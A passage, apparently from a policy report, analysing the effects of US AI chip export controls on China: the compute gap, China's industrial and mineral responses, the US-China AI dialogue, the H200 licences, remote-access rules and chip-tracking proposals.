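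Estimates of each country's total are rough for the same reasons. The 2025 Astral Codex Ten post estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. ChinaTalk's later figure of 16 times compares only the top laboratories. Both ratios are hard to check, because a rented chip in Malaysia may belong to a company from a second country and be training a model for a company from a third. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume chips can be tracked after sale and rented computing power can be detected, but provide no way to do either.

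### What would have happened without the controls

A steady lag of about six months is consistent with the controls having had no effect, and also with their having stopped China from catching up. Which is right depends on how many more chips Chinese laboratories would have had without the controls, a number nobody has observed. On ChinaTalk's figures, each doubling of computing power is equivalent to a little over three months of progress. If Chinese laboratories would otherwise have had twice as much computing power, the controls added about three months to the American lead. If they would have had four times as much, the controls account for roughly all of it. This calculation is crude because laboratories that copy American models do not need to match American computing power.

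Lack of money might have held Chinese laboratories back even without export controls. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, which would have rented about 6,000 H800s for a year at the price DeepSeek assumed. Investors valued the company at $65 billion by July 2026, so it could raise far more than it earned, and Alibaba and ByteDance are much richer. But the American advantage in computing power comes partly from American spending, so export controls don't explain all of it.

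The controls may also have changed what Chinese researchers worked on. Jin and colleagues found that after 2022 China's research shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently, and they connect the controls with China's turn to open models. They present this as an association, and similar work was growing elsewhere. If the controls caused some of the shift, China would have had more hardware with free access to Nvidia's chips, but perhaps less skill in using it. The effect of the controls would then be smaller than the number of missing chips suggests.

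A comparison of the lag before and after October 2022 would help, but CAISI's series on cyberattacks begins only in early 2025. Internal records from Chinese laboratories would be even more useful if they showed how many chips the laboratories had each quarter, where the chips came from, and which training runs were cut or postponed for lack of them. If the companies had planned much larger runs and had the money for them, the controls were probably holding them back. If their chips were often idle, or they would not have bought more at Nvidia's normal price, the controls mattered less. The premium that buyers in China pay for smuggled chips would be a simpler measure of how much the controls matter, since a high premium means that buyers with money cannot get the chips they want.

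The tighter rental rules of 2026 are a partial test of whether rented chips kept Chinese companies close to American ones. If they did, companies that depended on rented chips should slip further behind than companies with their own supply. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, the former name of Z.ai, had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek, meanwhile, was moving its software to Huawei's chips. But American laboratories were making their models harder to copy in the same months, so a longer lag in 2027 could have either cause. Release dates alone would not separate the two, but comparing how much rented capacity each company lost with its progress on tasks where copying helps little might.

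## China's response and the talks on AI

After October 2022, China spent more on its own chip industry and later restricted exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. Its published AI plans still focused mainly on spreading AI through the economy, and its leaders kept agreeing to talk to Washington about AI. China had already been pursuing self-reliance in chips for years, so the controls can have caused only part of what followed.

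### Self-reliance before and after October 2022

Beijing set up its main state chip fund in 2014, and the fund has had three rounds. In 2015, Beijing published targets for domestic chip production. Jin and colleagues note that China's five-year plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 both made technological self-reliance a national priority.

| Round | Capital, billion yuan | Increase on the round before |
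|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | – |
| 2019 | 204 | 47% |
| 2024 | 344 | 69% |

If the third round had grown by 47%, as the second did, it would have had about 300 billion yuan, which is 44 billion (about $6 billion) less than it actually had. That difference would reflect the October 2022 controls and every other change since 2019. The estimate is very rough, because local governments and tax breaks also fund Chinese chip factories. Earlier American restrictions may also explain some of the second round's growth, since that round came five months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. Still, the fund's history looks more like faster spending on an existing policy than a change of policy.

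Orders to buy Chinese products also predate the October 2022 rule. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Beijing had told government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a secret directive of September 2022 required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027.

The newer orders cover the products that Washington restricted. Reuters reported in late 2025 that China had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres and was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the tools for new capacity from Chinese firms. Before the controls, the state fund had spent little on toolmaking. The quota gives Chinese toolmakers customers whose engineers find faults in the machines. This support for toolmakers is probably the clearest effect of American policy on Chinese industrial policy, and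 Khan and Flynn had hoped it would come too late to matter.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it could then buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. Bessent had reason to play down China's progress, but the small orders fit the Treasury's 2021 warning that a ban would push Beijing away from American hardware. The orders don't show that the October 2022 rule had this effect by itself, because Washington had changed its limits several times by 2026, and that might make any buyer hesitate to depend on an American supplier.

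### Micron, gallium and rare earths

China's first formal response was mild, a complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. Such cases can take years. China first acted against an American company in May 2023, when its internet regulator said that products from the memory chip maker Micron had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator published no technical details. Micron was a convenient target because Chinese and South Korean firms also made memory chips.

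The measures on minerals came later and mattered more. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) dates the main steps from December 2024 onwards.

| Date | What China did | What had just happened | Reason Beijing gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Restricted purchases from Micron | Japan and the Netherlands had announced limits on chipmaking tools | Security of critical infrastructure |
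| July 2023 | Required licences to export gallium and germanium | The Dutch had published their detailed rules | National security |
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | Washington had widened its chip controls a day earlier | National security and non-proliferation |
| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths | Trump had announced global tariffs | National security and non-proliferation |
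| October 2025 | Extended the rare earth rules, including to some goods made abroad | Washington had extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed firms | Military use of Chinese materials abroad |

Beijing presented these steps as ordinary security policy, much as Washington had presented its own. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's Commerce Ministry, told the state-run Global Times that the mineral controls protected national security and helped prevent instability (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). The timing also suggests retaliation, but only the steps of 2023 and December 2024 were clearly responses to chip controls. The rare earth limits, which gave Beijing its strongest hold over American industry, began as a response to tariffs, and China might have imposed them during the tariff war even if it had been free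 to buy any chip.

China's October 2025 rules borrowed American methods. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export some goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, an approach similar to the US foreign direct product rule. The rules also singled out materials for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, almost the same threshold that Washington had applied to Chinese factories three years earlier.

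In 2021 Khan named the right materials but thought drastic action unlikely, and he seems to have underestimated how useful a threat to withhold them would be. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey figures showing that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and credits Beijing's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea that October, and in November China suspended its ban on mineral exports to the US for a year. On November 24, 2026, it extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, but kept its ban on sales to the US military.

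These measures deepened the trade conflict, and each government learned to use its own chokepoints against the other. Their link to AI safety is weaker, because a gallium shortage gives laboratories in either country no reason to cut their tests short unless the wider hostility leads their governments to demand faster results.

### Wide use or general intelligence

China's main AI plan since the controls, the "AI Plus" initiative that its cabinet published in August 2025, is about adoption. It calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it lists science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government among the places to use them. This focus on adoption may suggest that the controls did not convince Beijing that it must build AGI before the United States.

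The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) appeared two months later. They repeat the AI Plus programme and include the goal of seizing the high ground in industrial *applications* of AI. Their most urgent language is a call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and a few other technologies that foreigners can withhold. This suggests that the controls sped up China's effort to replace American hardware but had much less effect on what it wanted the hardware for.

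Some evidence does suggest that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong* AI, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. This came six months after the controls and five months after the release of ChatGPT, which is the more obvious prompt. The leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba have also named AGI as their goal. A government can leave that goal to companies and still benefit if one of them succeeds, and a secret state project would not appear in a published plan. But if the government thought AGI would decide which country was stronger, it would probably do more to concentrate its scarce chips in one or two laboratories, whereas China has spread them among many competing firms.

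### Open models after the controls

Chinese companies also began to publish many of their best models. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and Z.ai and Moonshot, which had offered both open and closed models, moved towards open ones. A foreign government cannot easily withhold a model that users already have, and Jin and colleagues asked whether the shift to openness was partly a response to American restrictions.

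One study measured part of the response on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers who want to build on a project can "fork" it, or copy it into their own account. The study counted forks in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the October 2022 controls, and the revisions of October 2023 and December 2024. It compared each week with the week before the event.

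Jin and colleagues found that forks (copies) of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week in the group they link to China and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference was widest around the events that directly restricted advanced computing.

The study did not have the programmers' locations, so it assigned every fork made up to hour 17 of the day to China and every later fork to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, in which that cut-off falls in the early afternoon in New York. If the study used those times without converting them, its Chinese group includes Europe's working day and the American morning. The Chinese group also covers 18 of the 24 hours, so a rise spread evenly around the clock would look three times as large in China as in the United States. The longer window alone cannot explain the reported difference of about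 twelvefold, but growth in Europe or India could account for part of the rest.

The dates also make these results harder to interpret. China's National Day holiday ran from October 1 to 7 in 2022, so many Chinese programmers were off work in the week before the October controls, and copying would have risen afterwards even without the controls. Jin and colleagues also compared copying of language-model projects with copying of unrelated projects. This would remove the holiday effect if the holiday reduced both kinds of copying equally, but the two figures above do not include that adjustment. DeepSeek released V3 within weeks of the December 2024 revision, which gave people a separate reason to copy code for language models. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American factories rather than restricting China's access to chips.

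The study's finding that Chinese researchers turned to methods that save computing power calls for similar caution. The study tracks the difference between the number of Chinese and American papers on those methods since the third quarter of 2022. China's output of AI papers was growing quickly anyway, so the difference could widen even if the share of Chinese papers on these methods did not rise.

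Jin and colleagues claim only an association between American policy and the growth of open AI in China, which is all their data support. Chinese policy had encouraged open collaboration since 2015, and the 2021 five-year plan promoted open-source communities. Small companies also publish models to win users from larger rivals. A better test would use programmers' stated locations and compare the weeks around American announcements with the same weeks in years without announcements.

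China's support for open-source AI is some evidence that it isn't racing to reach AGI alone. Xi Jinping called for open-source development at a conference in Shanghai in 2026, and a government in such a race would have reason to keep its companies' best work secret. If the export controls encouraged this openness, they also helped spread capable models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

### From Bali to Geneva

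According to the Carnegie Endowment, White House officials expected the October 2022 controls to further damage relations with China but thought that slowing China's technological progress was worth it. Biden and Xi still met in Bali on November 14, 2022, less than six weeks after the rule, and agreed to resume talks on climate change and other subjects. Beijing had suspended some of those talks in August because of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

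The attempt at calmer relations soon suffered a setback when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023 and Washington postponed its secretary of state's visit to Beijing. The presidents met again in California that November, a month after the Commerce Department tightened the chip limits, and agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI.

Those talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. One of the two leaders of the American delegation was Tarun Chhabra, who had done as much as anyone to cut off China's supply of chips. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Neither government announced an agreement, and there was no second round before Biden left office. The controls may have used up time and goodwill at the talks, but they did not keep China from attending.

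The one concrete result came outside that channel in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech Centrum.cz report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Both sides gave up little, since neither was known to want machines to make that decision, and the statement included no way to check compliance. Sixteen days later Washington widened the chip controls again, and the next day China banned gallium exports to the United States.

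### The dialogue of 2026

Under Trump, the two governments agreed to discuss AI safety again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first session was part of trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. Security officials and diplomats had led the earlier talks in Geneva, but the people discussing AI accidents were now also negotiating over tariffs and minerals.

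Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two sides announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits and that the two sides would meet again in November. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry kept the older term but said it respected the American wording.

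An incident channel between the US and China would be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing took it for an attack. According to the analyst Paul Triolo in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other, and to employ technical staff who can judge. They would also have to protect sensitive information, since an incident report can reveal what a model is able to do.

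Chinese commentators had similar plans. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that people involved in the negotiations had three aims, none of them about chips. They wanted to define and grade serious risks, to include more countries, and to settle which incidents each side must report, how soon, and what happens if it does not.

Bessent described the American aims in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods as well as to create the alert channel. Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to AI chips in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry said the move violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures.

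Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 anyway. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI and did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. That would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such commitment in any written statement. China's account mentioned only keeping AI under human control. Nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. The governments set the next session of the dialogue for November 27.

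### How the controls affected the talks

Three times, American officials tightened the chip controls shortly before the presidents met, and each meeting still produced a promise to talk.

| New American controls | Next meeting of the presidents | Days between | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Bali, November 14, 2022 | 38 | To resume talks on climate and other subjects |
| October 17, 2023 | California, November 15, 2023 | 29 | To hold talks on AI |
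| November 16, 2026 | Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | 3 | More cooperation on AI, according to China |

This pattern is partly due to the calendar, since the leaders of large economies hold their summits in November. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls block talks. When Beijing broke off talks in these years, it cited Taiwan. It suspended several channels after Pelosi's visit there in 2022, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

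The controls may have done more to restrict what the two sides could discuss than to keep them from meeting. The agenda so far consists of warnings, definitions and testing methods, which don't limit what either country can build. Neither government has publicly proposed limits on computing power, the subject on which critics expected the controls to ruin American credibility. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the near future, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The controls alone don't explain the lack of a treaty, since Trump has said that he opposes international rules that would stifle the technology.

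The controls may also have given Beijing a reason to bargain. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", and she sees Xi's warmth towards Trump as a way to do that. Zhou Mi, quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, said that China was being patient but had "many options" if the new rules hurt its companies. In the truce of 2025, Washington suspended its extension of the Entity List and China suspended its wider rare earth rules. Beijing was trading minerals for relief from export controls. It has not publicly offered safety measures in such a trade, such as letting inspectors into its data centres in return for better chips.

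The talks may depend more on American confidence than on Chinese need. Chan thinks Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him "more leeway" to approve them. Chris McGuire, who helped prepare the October 2022 controls, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder. His remark could support tighter controls, if China would stop trying to catch up and settle for an agreement once it fell far behind. But China would then also have less to offer and more reason to refuse a limit on AI development.

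## Chip sales and chip tracking since 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a plan to ration AI chips across most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it four months later and eventually approved sales to China of a much better chip than Biden's officials had still allowed. The Chinese government let in few of those chips, and by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped sending them. Compute governance research had more success in these two years. The US government adopted limited versions of two ideas missing from the October 2022 controls: that exporters should report who gets AI chips, and that cloud companies should check who rents them. Congress was considering a third, a requirement that chips have a way to verify their location.

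### The AI Diffusion rule

The AI Diffusion rule put every country into one of three groups. A few close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could not buy them. Most of the world was in a middle group, where small orders needed no licence, large ones needed approval and nobody could build the largest clusters. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives the main limits for the middle group, measured in Nvidia H100s or their equivalent in other chips.

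| Who | Limit in middle-group countries |
|---|---|
| One company, without a licence | About 1,700 H100s a year |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 after an agreement with Washington |
| A trusted cloud company, in any one country | 7% of its AI computing power |
| A trusted cloud company, in the whole group | 25% of its AI chips |

To earn trusted status, cloud companies had to meet security standards and report on their operations. American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States.

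The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a country without a large cluster might otherwise obtain a model trained on one. Companies could send weights trained on the largest clusters only to firms headquartered in allied countries, under strict cybersecurity standards, and could not store them in embargoed countries.

Officials wanted to keep the largest clusters and most powerful AI systems in the United States and a few allied countries without disturbing most ordinary trade. They also hoped that other governments would adopt American security standards in return for chips. They assumed, much as the NSC staff had in 2021, that scale would bring the next decade's major advances. The rule came closer than the October 2022 controls to what compute governance researchers had in mind, because access depended on a cluster's size and security. But American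 laboratories could still build clusters of any size at home, whether or not they took care with their models.

The Carnegie Endowment supported the three groups of countries but found several mistakes in the details. Someone who set up 30 shell companies could buy 51,000 H100s in a year without a licence, more than the cap for a whole country. Carnegie suggested lowering the licence-free allowance to about 300 chips. It also thought the favoured group was too small because it left out Poland, Switzerland and Israel, and it expected India to reach its cap soon.

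The rule was due to take effect on May 15, 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though the Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally withdraw it until November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Shortly before the repeal, the Carnegie Endowment warned that restricting one country after another would only move the smuggling elsewhere. After the United States imposed controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smugglers turned to Southeast Asia, and they might go next to India or Latin America. When the bureau withdrew the rule, it also began to require licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk that chips would end up in China.

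### From the H20 to the H200

Trump's officials began by tightening the controls on China. In April 2025 they told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to fit the 2023 limits. In July they said they would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China. This was odd, because export licences are supposed to depend on security and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

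In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, whose performance score of about 15,800 is more than three times the October 2022 limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The government now collected its money through a 25% import tariff, which it could charge because the chips passed through the United States on their way to China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

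The conditions in the Federal Register capped total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the seller had shipped to US users. That cap stops rising once American customers move to newer models, and the H200 was already two generations behind Nvidia's best. Sellers also had to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones, and buyers had to screen their own customers to keep restricted companies from using the chips remotely. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that an independent US laboratory had to test the chips.

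*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites records showing that the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

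Yet none of these chips had shipped by May. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). More buyers had licences by then (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

Much of the delay was on the Chinese side. In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s but required them to keep outside the mainland most of the chips the US allowed them to buy (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

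Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ended October 25. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales in that quarter. On November 17, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these products to China and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

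### Dependence again

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". In December he told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States does best when AI development worldwide relies on American technology, according to NDTV Profit's *Under Oath, Jensen Huang Says He Believes Nvidia Chips Are Being Smuggled*. Kessler had similarly defended the H200 decision in January, saying it would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write programs for its software, while Huawei gets fewer customers and less money to improve its own.

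Huang's argument revives part of Khan and Flynn's case for keeping China dependent on imported chips. But they had tied chip sales to a ban on selling China chipmaking tools and to the power to refuse sales to the Chinese army. Huang's version includes no threat to refuse any buyer, and Nvidia would lose money if Washington carried out such a threat. Khan and Flynn were also writing about chips in general, whereas the product at issue by 2026 was the H200, a chip for training and running large models.

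Several former officials rejected the revived argument. In July 2025 about twenty security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, asked the Commerce Department to reverse its decision on the H20, a chip they considered very good at running trained models. Chhabra expected China to drop American suppliers anyway once it could replace them.

China's response to the H200 fits Chhabra's view of Beijing's intentions. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, said that China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped sending them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Selling chips to China cannot keep it dependent on American suppliers if Beijing turns the chips away. The same policy might have worked in 2022, before three years of bans had given Beijing a reason to distrust those suppliers.

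Khan's financial argument for sales has also weakened. In November 2026 the investment bank Jefferies estimated that new limits on renting chips to Chinese customers could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no loss of revenue, because other customers were already waiting for its newest chips. If she is right, Nvidia will sell most of the chips it cannot sell for Chinese use to other customers.

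### Who rents the chips

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on renting out computing power. The bureau had previously advised that companies renting out computing power were not exporting anything, because they shipped no chips or software to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a major exception to that advice.

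A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to chips with a combined performance score above 12 million, as measured under the 2022 rule. About 760 H200s reach this threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, each with roughly the same processing power as an H200, so its cluster would have been almost three times the threshold. With 760 H800s, the same training run would have taken about five months instead of two.

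A Chinese company can still rent less than this at each of several data centres without a licence, provided the centres do not share work. This is more useful for running finished models than for training a large new one. The rule is also meant to stop companies from getting around it by paying a middleman. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a supplier also needs a licence if someone will use the rented power to train models for Chinese companies.

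Suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers, keep records, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The duty continues after the sale, so a data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs a licence for chips it already has. Data centres that were already serving such customers when the rule came out have 90 days to get one.

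The bureau also took a small step toward a chip registry, a record of who holds which chips. American-owned companies can send chips to their own operations in the five newly restricted countries without a licence if a monthly report lists each transaction's parties and their ultimate owners, the product, the quantity and the destination. Both of Khan's 2021 proposals, sales reports and customer checks, are now partly law, but the government still has no general list of where the world's AI chips are.

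The Treasury had resisted the 2022 controls, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the NSC wrote this rule and told the bureau to issue it. WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign that the agencies were split. It also questions the rule's legal basis, because the bureau had earlier urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently thinking it needed new powers to control rented computing. Congress has not passed the bill, so a company that loses business might challenge the rule in court.

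### How to find a chip

Customer checks don't help if chips have been smuggled to China. Location verification is meant to detect smuggling by measuring how quickly a chip responds to a message. It requires a secret digital key on the chip and a trusted server at a known location.

1. The server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the fresh number shows that the answer is not a recording.
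3. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.
4. Since no signal can travel faster than light, that time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a correct reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore at its nearest. Even if the signal had travelled through the air at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres.

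A slow reply is harder to interpret because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A chip in Malaysia on a bad connection might look as if it could be in China, and an inspector would then have to visit or try a closer server. A smuggler cannot make a distant chip reply sooner than the speed of light allows, but could extract its key and put it in another device near the server. The method therefore depends on how secure the chip's key is.

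Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. It also plans to inspect equipment in person after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not announced any penalties for refusing it.

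According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software can cryptographically verify that hardware is genuine only for Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. This excludes the H100 and H200, which are older but still useful to Chinese laboratories.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of chip tracking. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed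 this.

The Commerce Department could choose among inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chips. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), CSET concluded in September 2026 that signals were the cheapest option, and MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade. The bill would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to confirm they have a valid licence before going online.

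Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can bring chips back for the day. She also thought a deadline of up to a year for the security mechanisms was too long, given how fast AI is advancing. She says she has no legal experience, but her objection to predictable inspections is sound, and the department could address it when it writes the detailed rules.

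Two other bills would restrict what China can buy. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and its latest version would permanently ban selling China the most advanced ones or giving it remote access to them. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools for China (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). The MATCH Act is aimed at the allied tool ban that Khan and Flynn wanted, but the AI OVERWATCH Act would end the chip sales they wanted alongside that ban.

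By November the Senate had put all three bills into its version of the annual defence act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration gave technical advice on the bills but did not endorse them. Support for the bills had grown after the New York Times reported in October that Huang had a close relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips. The newspaper also reported that American intelligence officials believed she worked for China, which Beijing denies. Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12 but returned eleven days later after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back.

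On December 3 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was sending chips to China and that no company could stop smuggling alone. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren asking why the government had let him put national security at risk. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group that wants tighter controls said at least a couple of the measures had up to a 65% chance of passing. Congress had not agreed on a final text that day.

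### Proving what a chip computed

A chip in the right place with an approved customer might still be used to train a dangerous model. To rule that out, an inspector needs evidence of what the chip has been used for.

Yonadav Shavit described one method in the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. Later, the developer would show an inspector the data, the code and saved copies of the model. The inspector would rerun a few short stretches of the training and check whether the results matched the fingerprints.

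An inspector could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a developer used 10% of its chips for a secret training run, a sample of 50 would miss all of them only about 0.5% of the time. If it used 1%, a sample of 50 would miss them about 60% of the time, and the inspector would need to sample about 460 chips to bring the risk down to 1%.

Other researchers want to put a separate, tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip to check the chip's work as it happens. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses how governments might use such devices. The research is still well ahead of any product on sale.

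| Method | What it can show | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Who is renting | A condition of H200 licences since January; part of the November renting rule |
| Chip registry | Who has which chips | Monthly reports on some shipments to five countries |
| Location verification | Where a chip is | A bill in Congress; Nvidia software that some cloud companies must install |
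| Proof of computation | What a chip has done | Research; Nvidia's newest chips can prove only that they are genuine and correctly configured |

### From a blockade to an agreement

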